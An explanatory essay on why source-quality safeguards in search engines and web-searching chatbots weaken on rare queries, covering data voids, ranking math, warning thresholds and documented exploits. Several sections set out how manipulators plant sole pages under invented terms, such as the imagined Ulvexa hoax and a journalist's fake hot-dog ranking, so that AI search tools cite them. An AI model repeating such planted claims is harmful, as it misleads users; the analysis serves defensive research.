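# Why source-quality filters fail on obscure search queries, and how to test for it

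## How search systems judge sources, and what makes a query obscure

A search engine finds web pages that match a question and ranks them. A web-searching chatbot is a language model that searches the web, reads some of the results and writes one answer with citations. The two are becoming more alike. Google often shows a generated answer, called an AI summary, above its links, and ChatGPT may search the web on its own when a question calls for current information. Anyone can publish on the web, so the companies behind these systems rely on source-quality safeguards, which are any mechanisms for keeping unreliable sources out of results or answers, or for warning people about them.

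These safeguards tend to work best on well-known falsehoods. Health agencies, medical journals and fact-checkers have already written about whether vaccines cause autism, and earlier searchers have left a record of which results they used. Much less of this information exists for a question about a town of 500 people or a phrase coined last week. Each such question is rare, but together they make up a sizeable share of all searches.

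### From a question to an answer

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who wants the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on the surface of some immune cells. Suppose the researcher tries Google first. Google searches an index, a stored record of pages its software has already visited, rather than the live web, so a page outside the index cannot appear, however good it is.

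According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, language models then work out what the words mean, correct spelling and match synonyms, so a search about changing a laptop's brightness also finds a manual about adjusting it. Google then weights its signals according to the kind of query. Freshness counts for more in a search about current news than in one for a dictionary definition, so a request for "the latest" on CCR8 should favor recent pages.

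Search systems judge relevance before quality. The most basic sign of relevance is that a page contains the searcher's keywords, and Google also uses aggregated data on how people have interacted with results. Among the pages that look relevant, its systems try to put first those that show expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. One sign they use is whether other prominent websites link to the page or refer to it. These signals are proxies that don't measure whether a page's statements are true, so they work to the extent that well-linked pages are also accurate.

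The order of results matters because few people look far down the list. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) reported that users went on to a second page of results in fewer than 3 percent of Bing queries. Michael Golebiewski worked on Bing.

Google's AI summaries start from the same ranking. According to Google's guide for website owners, its core ranking systems retrieve pages from the index, and a model uses those pages to write a response with links. The model also sends out several related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". If the ranking puts a bad page near the top, the model can use that page in its summary.

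ChatGPT adds another step between the researcher and the index. It typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. For business and university accounts, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a recipient. In OpenAI's example, the CCR8 question becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the first results, ChatGPT may send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025" (CHS-114 is an experimental drug's code name). OpenAI says that ChatGPT ranks results by multiple factors to find relevant and reliable information, but the help page does not list those factors. The model then selects sources and writes its answer.

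The rewriting can turn an ordinary question into an obscure query before it reaches the index, without the user seeing the change. For example, many people might ask about new cancer drugs, but very few would search for a drug's code name together with the word "conference".

### Where the safeguards act

The main safeguards differ in what they judge and in when they act.

| Safeguard | What it judges | Where it acts |
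|---|---|---|
| Site ratings and blocklists | A whole website | Retrieval, ranking or source selection |
| Link signals | A page or site, by who links to it | Ranking |
| Click signals | A result for a given query, by what earlier searchers did | Ranking |
| Human rater guidelines | Sample pages and sets of results | Tests of changes to the ranking |
| Fact-check matching | A single claim | Results page or written answer |
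| Warning banners | All the results for one query | Top of the results page |
| The model's own caution | The retrieved text and the draft answer | Source selection and writing |

A site rating applies one judgment to everything a website publishes. Researchers often express it as a domain quality score. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of scores from 0 to 1, in which infowars.com gets 0.05 and naturalnews.com, which has carried conspiracy theories about Covid lockdowns, gets 0. A blocklist is the strictest form of site rating, because the operator drops every page from the sites on the list. Auditors use domain quality scores to measure search engines from the outside, but the engines do not necessarily rank by them. Google's public account of its ranking mentions no such score.

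In the US government's antitrust case against Google, the court described data on queries and clicks as the "raw material that Google uses to improve search services", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. The data cover which links people click and how long they hover over them.

Google hires human raters through outside firms to judge how well pages achieve their purpose. The raters also compare results from the current search system side by side with results from a version under test. Google says these ratings help it measure whether its systems are working but do not directly change where a page appears. For example, a rater's low mark for a page about CCR8 would not lower that page's position, but along with many other marks it might lead Google to keep or drop a change to the ranking as a whole.

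Raters also apply stricter standards to some subjects than to others. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) reserve the highest standards for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, those that could seriously affect health, finances, safety or society. Tsunami evacuation routes belong to this class, but music award winners and news of a local high school basketball game do not. Google adds that "many or most" topics fall outside it and do not need a high level of accuracy to prevent harm. This is a sensible use of raters' time, but it means that pages on minor subjects are deliberately held to a lower standard of accuracy. The same edition added examples for rating AI summaries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*.

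In fact-check matching, a platform attaches a fact-checker's published verdict on a particular claim wherever it recognizes that claim. Social media sites have labeled posts this way, and a search engine or chatbot can do something similar if its software can tell that a page or a draft answer repeats a fact-checked claim. Warning banners don't require a verdict on a specific claim. Google has placed them above results that it judged unreliable, irrelevant or fast-changing.

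The remaining safeguard is the chatbot itself, which can prefer one source to another, point out that its sources are thin or disagree, or decline to answer. OpenAI warns users that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and advises them to open the cited source and check it. This leaves readers with part of the work of judging sources, but they see one finished answer instead of the page of competing links a search engine would have shown.

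### Head, middle and long tail

A small number of search queries, such as "Facebook", recur constantly and form the head of the distribution. Fairly common queries form the middle. The long tail is made up of the very many distinct queries that people rarely ask, but that together account for a sizeable share of searches. There are no fixed boundaries between these three groups.

Tail queries are individually rare, but together they can make up a large share of searches. Suppose people ask 10 popular queries 1,000 times each and another 10,000 queries once each. The popular queries are about 0.1% of the distinct queries but account for half of the 20,000 searches, and the tail queries account for the other half.

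Real figures look similar. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), from the antitrust case against Google, reports economist Michael Whinston's comparison of the search phrases that Google and Bing received over the same period. Of the distinct phrases, 93 percent appeared only on Google, 4.8 percent only on Bing, and 2.2 percent on both. But the shared phrases were mostly frequent ones, so the Google-only phrases made up only about half of all searches. Most of the other half must therefore come from the shared 2.2 percent. This is one side's expert evidence, offered to show that Google's size gives it an advantage on rare queries. It also measures which engine received a phrase, which is only a rough stand-in for how rare the phrase is.

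A better-known number comes from Google, which says that 15 percent of the searches it sees every day are new. The figure has hardly changed in years. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) traces it from 25 percent in 2007 to 15 percent in 2013, and Google repeated the 15 percent in February 2022. At a later event in New York, Google's John Mueller said he had expected language models to raise the share, but that it was "still hovering around that number", according to notes taken there and reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*.

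The 15 percent figure counts queries with unfamiliar wording, which need not be about obscure subjects. A query can be new because of a typing error or an unusual turn of phrase, and the searcher may want something that thousands of people have asked for in other words. Google's synonym matching exists for such cases. A query that one other person typed in 2019 is rare, but it doesn't count as new. Neither this figure nor Whinston's measures how many searches concern subjects that few people ask about, which would be more useful to know.

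### Data voids

A data void is a query for which relevant, reliable pages are scarce or absent. Golebiewski coined the term in 2018. He and boyd applied it to search terms "for which the available relevant data is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic."

One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 inhabitants. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly automatic entries from services such as AccuWeather and City-Data.com, which generate a page for every town in the country, plus a few Wikipedia entries, news stories and court records. Golebiewski and boyd found very few Bing searches for the name in February 2018, and those were probably their own. They judged that anyone who wrote new pages containing the town's name, and did a little work to help them rank, could reach the first page fairly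 easily. The number of results an engine reports is evidently a poor guide to whether a void exists.

Later writers define data voids differently. Robertson and colleagues include searches whose results are unstable, as well as those where unreliable or irrelevant websites dominate. Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Void Exploits*, limit the term to a lack of relevant information for the searcher's keywords, and add that a void is not a problem in itself. Golebiewski and boyd make a similar point in the longer 2019 version of their report, which sorts voids into five types. They say most can be harmless until something sends many people to the same term at once.

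The summary of Golebiewski and boyd on Microsoft's website describes a void as a query with few or no results, "especially when the query is rather obscure, or not searched often." That wording doesn't separate how few pages exist on a topic from how few people search for it. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### Three meanings of "obscure"

A query can be obscure because few people ask it, because few reliable pages answer it, or because no rater or fact-checker has looked at the claims and sites it brings up.

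Low demand alone isn't necessarily a problem. Hardly anyone will ever search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", but there are usually company announcements and conference abstracts about a drug in development, and a search engine that finds them can answer well. A data void comes from a low supply of reliable pages, so a query that matches hundreds of pages is still a void if none of them is reliable.

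Prior review is another separate factor, and websites and individual claims are reviewed separately. Infowars has a very low domain quality score, yet an article there may contain a claim that no fact-checker has examined. A debunked claim can also appear on a new website that nobody has rated. Reviewers have limited time and presumably focus on material with large audiences, so reviews tend to come after a website or claim has become popular.

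During breaking news, a query can be obscure in one of these three senses but not in another. Few people had ever searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a Baptist church there in November 2017. Searches for the name then shot up, so the query was no longer obscure in terms of demand. But for the first few hours there were almost no reliable pages about the attack, and fact-checkers had not had time to look at the rumors. Legitimate coverage eventually fills this kind of void, but Harrold-Oklaunion has had no such rush of reporters.

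Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026), in *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media*, turn the mismatch between demand and supply into a number. Their measure of demand is Google Trends data and Wikipedia page views; for supply they count Facebook posts, tweets and news articles. They divide each series by its own average over the whole period, to give rescaled supply $\hat{s}_t$ and rescaled demand $\hat{d}_t$ at time $t$, and subtract:

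$$\delta_t = \hat{s}_t - \hat{d}_t$$

An unusually large negative $\delta_t$ counts as a void. If a vaccine's approval triples the normal volume of posts and articles while searches rise to ten times their normal level, then $\delta_t = 3 - 10 = -7$, and the method may report a void although more material is available than usual. The method was applied to Covid vaccines in six European countries between January 2020 and April 2021, and it detected voids around events such as the start of vaccination and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine. Low-quality content made up a larger share of what circulated in those periods. This is a correlation, and the same events could have drawn both the searchers and the people who publish misinformation.

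The measure works much better for breaking news than for a place like Harrold-Oklaunion. It counts all content on a subject, reliable or not, and compares each subject only with its own past. If a town always has few searchers and few pages, both rescaled series stay near 1 and their difference stays near 0, so Scalco and colleagues would class the town as in balance.

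## Why each safeguard weakens as a query becomes rarer

Few people search for a place like Harrold-Oklaunion and few web pages cover it, so a search system has little evidence for judging sources. Ratings, clicks, links and fact-checks all depend on someone taking an interest in a site or a claim. A language model's background knowledge depends on people's interest too, because it comes mostly from text they wrote. When hardly anyone has looked at a subject, all of these are scarce at the same time.

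*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives an imaginary example in which a parent asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The supplement is a hoax. Its promoters chose a name that appeared nowhere online, wrote the only pages about it, and praised it on a parents' forum. Like the question of whether vaccines cause autism, this one concerns a false claim about children's health, but there is far less information for the safeguards to use.

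### Site ratings

Site ratings don't help with sites that nobody has rated. NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sources, covers more than 35,000 of them. The publishers of those sources account for over 95 percent of online engagement with news, according to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, so the sites it leaves out tend to have small audiences. Microsoft, which shows NewsGuard's ratings in a search tool for students, tells users that an unrated site isn't necessarily bad.

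A great many sites are unrated. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted between 45 and 51 million web domains in each of three monthly snapshots from late 2024. One of the largest sets of expert scores covers 11,520, or about one domain in 4,000. Most of the domains aren't news sites and few people see them, so the ratio exaggerates the gap for an ordinary search, but rare queries bring up more of them. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) found that most of the results it collected had no NewsGuard data, and suggested that its queries had turned up obscure sites that were a low priority for rating. Similarly, only about 890,000 of the 1.4 million Google results pages that Robertson and colleagues collected in October 2023 included a rated site that wasn't social media.

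A filter's designer has to decide how to handle unrated sites. *CRED-1* (2026), a public list of websites with known credibility problems, tells its users to treat any site missing from the list as neutral or unknown, not as reliable. A blocklist lets unrated sites through, including the Ulvexa pages. Showing only sites with good ratings would remove those pages, but it would also remove the website of a small town's historical society. The choice matters less for a common query, because plenty of well-rated sites remain either way.

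Software can extend ratings to more sites, but some methods also depend on people having noticed a site. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) used the fact that sites shared in the same Telegram chats tend to be similarly reliable. Its best model, which also used article text, put 63 percent of news sites in the correct class out of three, compared with 36 percent for random guessing. It recognized 101 of 171 unreliable sites. The method had to leave 310 of its 4,884 training sites out of the network because people hadn't shared them alongside other sites more often than chance would predict. It would have no network data for a site that nobody shares.

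Kondrup and colleagues use hyperlinks and page text, which exist for much more of the web. Their model cut the average error on a 0-to-1 scale from 0.162 to 0.107. But they could measure that error only on sites that experts had already scored, so it may be larger on obscure sites.

Even complete site ratings would miss some unreliable pages, because some large sites let anyone post. Keßler and colleagues excluded Facebook and YouTube from their analysis because their content is so varied. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 publishing platforms linked to sites that AI search tools cite. At 15 of them, new users faced low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. For example, Ulvexa's promoters could publish on Medium, where their page would share a domain with thousands of careful articles.

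### Clicks and links

Click signals are less informative when fewer people run the same search. Suppose 4,000 people search for a phrase and 3,000 of them choose the same result. If these searchers are typical, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who prefer that result runs from about 74 to 76 percent. If four people search and three choose it, the interval runs from about 30 to 95 percent, so the clicks give the engine very little information. Golebiewski and boyd attribute poor results for rare terms partly to this lack of earlier searches to learn from and partly to a lack of pages.

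The few people who enter a rare query may also be unusual. Golebiewski and boyd observe that people who begin a query with "Jews are" often have disturbing intentions. If an engine learned from their clicks, it could rank hateful pages higher. Ulvexa's first searchers would be parents who had just read a glowing recommendation, and they might well prefer pages that agreed with it.

Language models let a search engine use evidence from similar queries, which helps a lot when the wording is rare but the subject is common. They can also help it recognize that the parent wants safety information about a supplement. But clicks on pages about vitamin D provide no evidence about whether Ulvexa is safe.

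Links have much the same weakness. A reliable page on a popular subject may have links from thousands of other sites, which a new page would struggle to match. The best page on an obscure subject may have only two or three, so a worse page could overtake it by buying a few. If a good page and a bad one are both new and have no links, this signal can't separate them.

### Fact-checks

Fact-check matching requires an existing verdict on the claim. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says it can't write about every incorrect claim it sees and usually favors those with wider reach. For example, it would be more likely to cover an incorrect claim by the prime minister on national radio than one by a councillor on local radio. Full Fact gives priority to claims that could do the most harm, but its *How we fact check* lists wide sharing and media prominence among the signs of harm.

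Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes a model for assessing the harm a particular false claim could cause. Fact-checkers who used it could give higher priority to a claim that reaches few people but might injure them, such as the claim that Ulvexa is safe for children, though they would still have to come across the claim first.

Fact-checkers have published few verdicts relative to the web's tens of millions of domains. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) quotes a count of more than 250,000 fact-checks tagged with ClaimReview, a label in a page's code that lets platforms recognize a fact-check. Google used to display tagged fact-checks differently from other results, but stopped in June 2025, describing the displays as little used and saying the change would not affect ranking (Google, 2025). According to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder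 to trust*, searchers now see a generic result without the fact-checker's conclusion. So this safeguard is now weaker on Google for popular claims too.

### Ranking is relative, but quality is absolute

A ranking system puts matching pages in order. If three pages match and all three are false, one of them still comes first.

Common ways of training ranking models have this limitation built in. A model gives each page $i$ a score $s_i$. One widely used training objective, which Buyl, Missault and Sondag (2023), in *RankFormer*, call the softmax loss, turns the scores for one query into shares:

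$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Training then adjusts the scores so that the results people chose get the largest shares. If the model adds the same number $k$ to every score, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow by a factor of $e^k$, which cancels out. Scores of 9, 8 and 7 therefore produce the same shares as scores of 2, 1 and 0, about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Because adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged (*Explain then Rank*, 2024), training doesn't push the model to score a good list higher than a bad one. *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal* (2021) also reports that the scores of neural ranking models aren't calibrated across queries. A score of 9 for a vaccine page may not mean the same thing as a 9 for an Ulvexa page.

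Ranking models also tend to learn nothing from searches in which nobody clicked a result, even though those results may have been very bad. With no clicks, every label is zero, and so is the softmax loss. Buyl and colleagues added an objective that predicts the quality of the whole list, and their model beat the alternatives in offline tests on Amazon's search data. Designers can therefore build in an absolute judgment of the results, and Google's warning banners must already rest on one. It isn't publicly known how far Google's main ranking has the same limitation. Even a perfect absolute score for relevance would not show whether a page is reliable, since the promoters' own page is highly relevant to a question about Ulvexa.

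Readers and chatbots can also compare competing pages. If 200 pages discuss a medicine, one that gives a strange dose is easy to spot. But when only two pages discuss it and the same person wrote both, their agreement may look like confirmation even though it is worthless as evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that older pages may also dilute the influence of a new one. Someone looking at a list of links might notice that they all lead to blogs and fringe forums. Guerra and colleagues argue that a chatbot's single written answer hides such warning signs.

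### What the model already knows

A chatbot can more easily reject a false page if its training covered the subject. For example, the claim that vaccines cause autism contradicts a large amount of text that a model has probably seen. Guerra and colleagues point out that the topics of data voids are unlikely to appear in the training data, which makes the model depend on web search. It then has little knowledge to check the results against.

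An unfamiliar name is a poor warning sign by itself, because most unfamiliar names are legitimate. An experimental drug such as CHS-114 or a phone released last week could be as unfamiliar to a model as Ulvexa. A chatbot that distrusted everything new would be of little use for questions about recent developments, which are a main reason to search the web.

The model can also judge how a page is written, such as its use of technical terms, statistics and citations. But anyone can add these, and Keßler and colleagues warn that unreliable sources are getting better at imitating good journalism. A more promising safeguard is to count the sources and check whether they are independent. The model could then tell the parent that everything it found seems to come from the supplement's promoters. This check requires no prior knowledge of Ulvexa, so rarity should weaken it less than the other safeguards,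 if developers train models to do it.

### Scarcity and coverage

Several mediocre safeguards can work well together if they miss different pages. Suppose three filters each catch 60 percent of unreliable pages. If their misses are independent, only 6.4 percent of those pages ($0.4^3$) get past all three. If they all miss the same pages, 40 percent get past. Rare subjects are probably closer to the second case, because a site that nobody has rated is also likely to lack clicks, links and fact-checks.

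Poor coverage by safeguards is a separate problem from a shortage of reliable pages, and an invented example can pull the two apart. Let $G$ be the number of reliable pages that match a query, $B$ the number of unreliable ones, and $c$ the share of unreliable pages that the safeguards catch. Assume that the safeguards never remove a reliable page. Then $B(1-c)$ unreliable pages get through, and the unreliable share of everything that passes is:

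$$\frac{B(1-c)}{G + B(1-c)}$$

| Invented query | $G$ | $B$ | $c$ | Unreliable share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, good coverage | 180 | 20 | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| Common, poor coverage | 180 | 20 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Rare, good coverage | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 17% |
| Rare, poor coverage | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 64% |

These figures are best read as totals over many similar queries, because a filter can't catch a fraction of a page. Poor coverage alone raises the unreliable share from 1.1 to 9 percent, and scarcity alone raises it to 17 percent. Together they raise it to 64 percent.

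The two causes multiply, which is easier to see from the ratio of unreliable to reliable pages after filtering:

$$\frac{B}{G}(1-c)$$

Between the common query and the rare one, $B/G$ rises 18-fold, from 1/9 to 2, and $1-c$ rises ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9, so the ratio grows 162-fold. With other invented numbers, coverage could matter more than scarcity. The formula uses the number of unreliable pages for each reliable one, not the total number of pages, so a query with only nine reliable pages and one unreliable page has the same $B/G$ as the common query here.

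The remedies differ too. Rating more sites and checking more claims raises $c$, while publishing more reliable pages raises $G$. If $c$ stayed at 0.1, five more reliable pages would cut the rare query's unreliable share from 64 to 23 percent. Filtering alone would have to catch 99.4 percent of unreliable pages to reach the common query's 1.1 percent.

No reliable pages about Ulvexa exist, so any page that gets through the filter is unreliable. A perfect filter would return nothing, which may be the best available result. Golebiewski and boyd doubt that removing malicious content can solve the problem, because more can easily take its place if nobody supplies anything better.

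### When to show a warning

A system that doesn't remove doubtful pages can still warn about them. It can then err by staying silent about bad results or by warning about good ones. Let $p$ be the system's estimate of the probability that the results are unreliable, $M$ the harm from a missed warning, and $F$ the harm from a false alarm. A warning does less expected harm than silence when $pM > (1-p)F$, which rearranges to:

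$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, the system should warn whenever $p$ is above 50 percent. A designer who considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed warning would set the threshold at 90 percent.

If unreliable results are uncommon, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag reliable ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 results pages are unreliable, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the others. It would produce 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Searchers might start to ignore the warnings, and the owners of small, honest sites would have reason to complain. Robertson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that warnings about sources with unknown reputations may slightly reduce trust in accurate sources.

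A high threshold requires strong evidence, which rare queries seldom provide. Suppose again that 1 in 100 results pages is unreliable. The Ulvexa results have no ratings, no links and apparently only one author. If this pattern were 25 times as common among unreliable results as among reliable ones, $p$ would rise from 1 percent to about 20 percent. That would worry most parents, but it is far below the 90 percent threshold. A page of results from Infowars could cross the threshold, because raters have already judged the site. Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google set a very conservative threshold for its banners on low-quality results, giving more weight to false alarms than to missed warnings.

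A milder warning can justify a lower threshold. An unnecessary note in a chatbot's answer that all the information comes from a product's promoters would do little harm. If it were a tenth as harmful as a missed warning, the threshold would fall to about 9 percent, and the Ulvexa answer would carry the note.

### The case against the theory

Weaker safeguards matter only if rare queries lead to unreliable pages. If $B$ is zero, the unreliable share is zero even when the safeguards catch nothing. There are reasons to think that many rare queries don't lead to such pages. Manipulators want an audience, so they have little reason to write about a subject that four people look up each month. Guerra and colleagues also note that established web domains, which search engines index automatically, are fewer and more expensive than new ones, so manipulation that relies on them is hard to scale up.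 Golebiewski and boyd similarly hold that most voids can be harmless until an event draws people to them.

This seems right for many questions that people think up themselves, such as when a small town's library opens. It is less convincing when manipulators choose the query. Ulvexa's promoters don't have to guess what parents will search for, because they invented the name and can spread it on forums. Outdated prices and honest mistakes also count toward $B$, so not every unreliable page comes from a manipulator.

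Another objection is that many obscure subjects have one good specialist source, such as an official registry or a museum catalogue, and one page is enough if the search engine ranks it first. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes such a case with telephone area codes. A free official registry supplies every fact, nobody disputes the facts, and specialist directories had already published pages.

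But the same case shows how vulnerable a specialist source can be to a site with stronger links. The existing pages were on sites with Domain Ratings (a commercial measure of link strength, up to 100) between 13 and 83. The newcomer's site had a rating of 90, and no comparably strong site had a page for each code. The study compares the situation to a data void. The newcomer could easily get the facts right because they were free and undisputed, but a careless site with equally strong links would have had the same advantage. Area codes are also an unusually easy subject. The study lists six conditions that made its case unrepresentative, including the registry and the lack of dispute, and says that most subjects in most industries meet none of them.

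Selective indexing by search engines reduces the risk only if it favors reliable pages. Engines don't index many bad pages, and a new site that nobody links to may go unnoticed, so the effective value of $B$ can be much lower than the number of unreliable pages on the web. But engines also miss good pages from small sites. If an engine indexes half of the reliable pages and half of the unreliable ones, $B/G$ stays the same. Manipulators also have more reason than a local historian to work at getting indexed. They can submit a new site to the search engine, buy an older domain, or post on a large platform that the engine already visits.

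## Documented data voids and how they were exploited

In 2016, danah boyd was reading online forums where people discussed how to manipulate Google by capturing search terms that few others used. At Bing, Michael Golebiewski was watching conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups refine the same techniques. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines at the time never told users there was too little information on a subject, because their designers had built them to return something.

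Documented cases can show that people exploit data voids and how they do it, but not how often, because journalists and researchers write about striking failures and rarely record the searches that went well. The cases also don't usually show that obscurity caused the failure, which would require a comparison with similar queries on well-covered subjects.

### Five types of data void

In 2019, Golebiewski and boyd sorted voids into five types. The traffic column below is a judgment based on their definitions and examples, not a measurement.

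| Type | Why reliable pages are missing | Search traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Reporters haven't had time to publish | Very high for a short time |
| Strategic new terms | Only the people promoting the term write about it | Low until the news or social media spread it |
| Outdated terms | Writers have moved on to a newer term | Probably modest and falling |
| Fragmented concepts | Reliable pages exist but use other words | Sometimes high |
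| Problematic queries | Reputable writers don't use the phrase | Usually low |

Only outdated terms and problematic queries are likely to remain rarely searched. The 2018 version of the report even counted image searches for "CEO", a common query, as a void because they returned dozens of pictures of white men.

The Sutherland Springs shooting is the main example of a data void created by breaking news. Soon afterward, people on several forums began a coordinated attempt to link the gunman to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) quotes the report's account of their methods. The forum users posted on Twitter and Reddit, knowing that search engines promoted posts from these sites when they had no other results, and used fake accounts to ask journalists leading questions. They soon influenced the first page of results and got "Antifa" into the autocomplete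 suggestions.

A Newsweek journalist wrote about the campaign under the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search pages cut off the end of the headline, so searchers saw only the accusation. A site rating would not have helped, because Newsweek is an established magazine and its article reported on the rumor.

People who promote a new term have longer to prepare. Believers in the conspiracy theory that victims of mass shootings are "crisis actors", or performers, had been publishing pages and videos about it for years before most people heard the phrase. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a student, David Hogg, had a chance to deny the theory in a CNN interview. Other programs picked up the term, and more people searched for it. Nearly every search returned the conspiracy theorists' material first, until debunking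 videos began to overtake it. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019), in its summary of the report, describes new terms as particularly dangerous when they coincide with breaking news, as this one did.

Manipulators don't always win the top result for an invented phrase. In 2004 a company ran a contest to rank first on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had never appeared on the web. Search consultants published a flood of pages, but the blogger Anil Dash won with a single post that he asked his readers to link to. Nieman Lab attributes his win to those links and to his blog's existing standing with Google. Link signals can evidently work on a brand-new phrase if a respected site competes for it.

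Problematic queries are phrases that reputable writers have little reason to use. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015, wrote in his manifesto that he had searched Google for "black on white crime". The first website he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Golebiewski and boyd observe that few people searched for this phrase and only white supremacist communities made websites using it. The manifesto is Roof's own account, so it is weak evidence that the search changed his views. News coverage of the murders later added better pages to the results. White nationalists then moved to a different phrase, which opened a new void.

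Outdated terms create voids more slowly. If doctors rename a disease and clinics update their websites, some patients may keep searching for the old name, which few new pages use. Because search engines often favor fresh content, a recent page selling a fake cure could then outrank older, accurate ones. Golebiewski and boyd consider outdated terms and problematic queries much easier for search engines to deal with than new terms or breaking news, presumably because the first two last long enough for someone to notice them.

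Fragmented concepts arise when opposing political groups use different terms for the same subject, so people who search with one side's terms find mostly that side's pages. Manipulators can widen this split on purpose, but it can also happen when people search for words they have just heard.

### "Do your own research"

*Searching for Alternative Facts* (Tripodi, 2018) describes how Republicans in a women's group and a college group looked for information. Tripodi, a sociologist, spent eight months among them in two Virginia cities, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The groups' members distrusted mainstream news and told her that people should "do their own research". When she asked what this involved, everyone she spoke to began with a Google search. Many assumed that the top results were the most accurate or represented a consensus. One woman took the lack of other views in her results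 as a sign that none existed.

The people Tripodi studied often searched for exact phrases from speeches and news stories, so she did the same. In September 2017, during her fieldwork, President Trump called for the firing of football players who knelt during the national anthem, and news stories disputed whether the protests were driving viewers away. When she searched for "NFL ratings down" the following January, all the top headlines reported a decline in viewers. A search for "NFL ratings up" returned an entirely different set of links, with headlines about fans who still supported the league.

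Her other example came from the 2017 race for governor of Virginia. At a Republican phone bank, her script included the claim that the Democrat, Ralph Northam, had approved $1.4 million for a fake Chinese company. She asked the organizer what evidence she could send to doubters, and he said they could "Google it!" A search for "Northam Fake Chinese Company" returned a local newspaper article and a FactCheck.org page on what the claim left out. When she added "1.4million", a figure from the attack ads, she got mostly Republican-leaning pages.

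One person ran these few searches, and Tripodi acknowledges that her participants might have seen different results. She didn't study liberals, although she expects they use Google in much the same way. National football and a governor's race also weren't obscure subjects. Both had plenty of coverage, but a small change in wording was enough to move the searcher away from some of it.

Manipulators can exploit this habit by choosing the phrase. Golebiewski and boyd describe people who set up websites about a rare term and then mention it on talk radio or in Wikipedia, where curious people will come across it. A more direct method is the search directive, a post or message that urges people to search for a particular phrase. (Auditors have also used these posts as a source of test queries.) Someone who follows one may feel they are checking a claim independently, but the person who made the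 claim has chosen the search phrase and therefore much of what the search returns.

A phrase can have the same effect without an explicit instruction. The Benton Institute's *How ‘Googling it’ can send conservatives down secret rabbit holes* reports that when a user typed "Russia collusion", Google's first suggestion for the next word was "delusion". Tripodi said that the television host Tucker Carlson had used the phrase "collusion delusion" but that nobody in the mainstream media had.

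### Errors in AI search

An AI summary can base its whole answer on one bad page. In May 2024, shortly after Google introduced its summaries to all US users as "AI Overviews", one of them advised people to eat at least one small rock a day. Google's *AI Overviews* (2024) explained that practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. Few serious pages addressed the question, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the summary linked to that page.

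Site ratings and checks against the cited page would probably both have missed this error. A geological software company is a respectable source for a question about rocks, so a site rating might well have favored it. The summary also agreed with the page it cited.

Google called the rock question a data void and said that the errors were generally on uncommon queries. This is plausible, but users had chosen the examples, and some users seemed to be trying to produce mistakes. Strange questions would dominate the examples even if the summaries were just as unreliable on ordinary ones. Another summary suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, advice that came from a discussion forum. The web has many good pages about pizza, so a lack of good sources probably doesn't explain that error.

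Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on the use of satire and forum posts. It also reported that content breaking its policies had appeared on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI summary. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it isn't an error rate.

Two years later, a BBC reporter showed that one invented page could still be enough to mislead Google and ChatGPT. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes posting an article on his little-visited personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, both Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best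 Anything* reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude was not, though Gizmodo couldn't tell whether Claude was better at screening out such pages or just slower to find this one.

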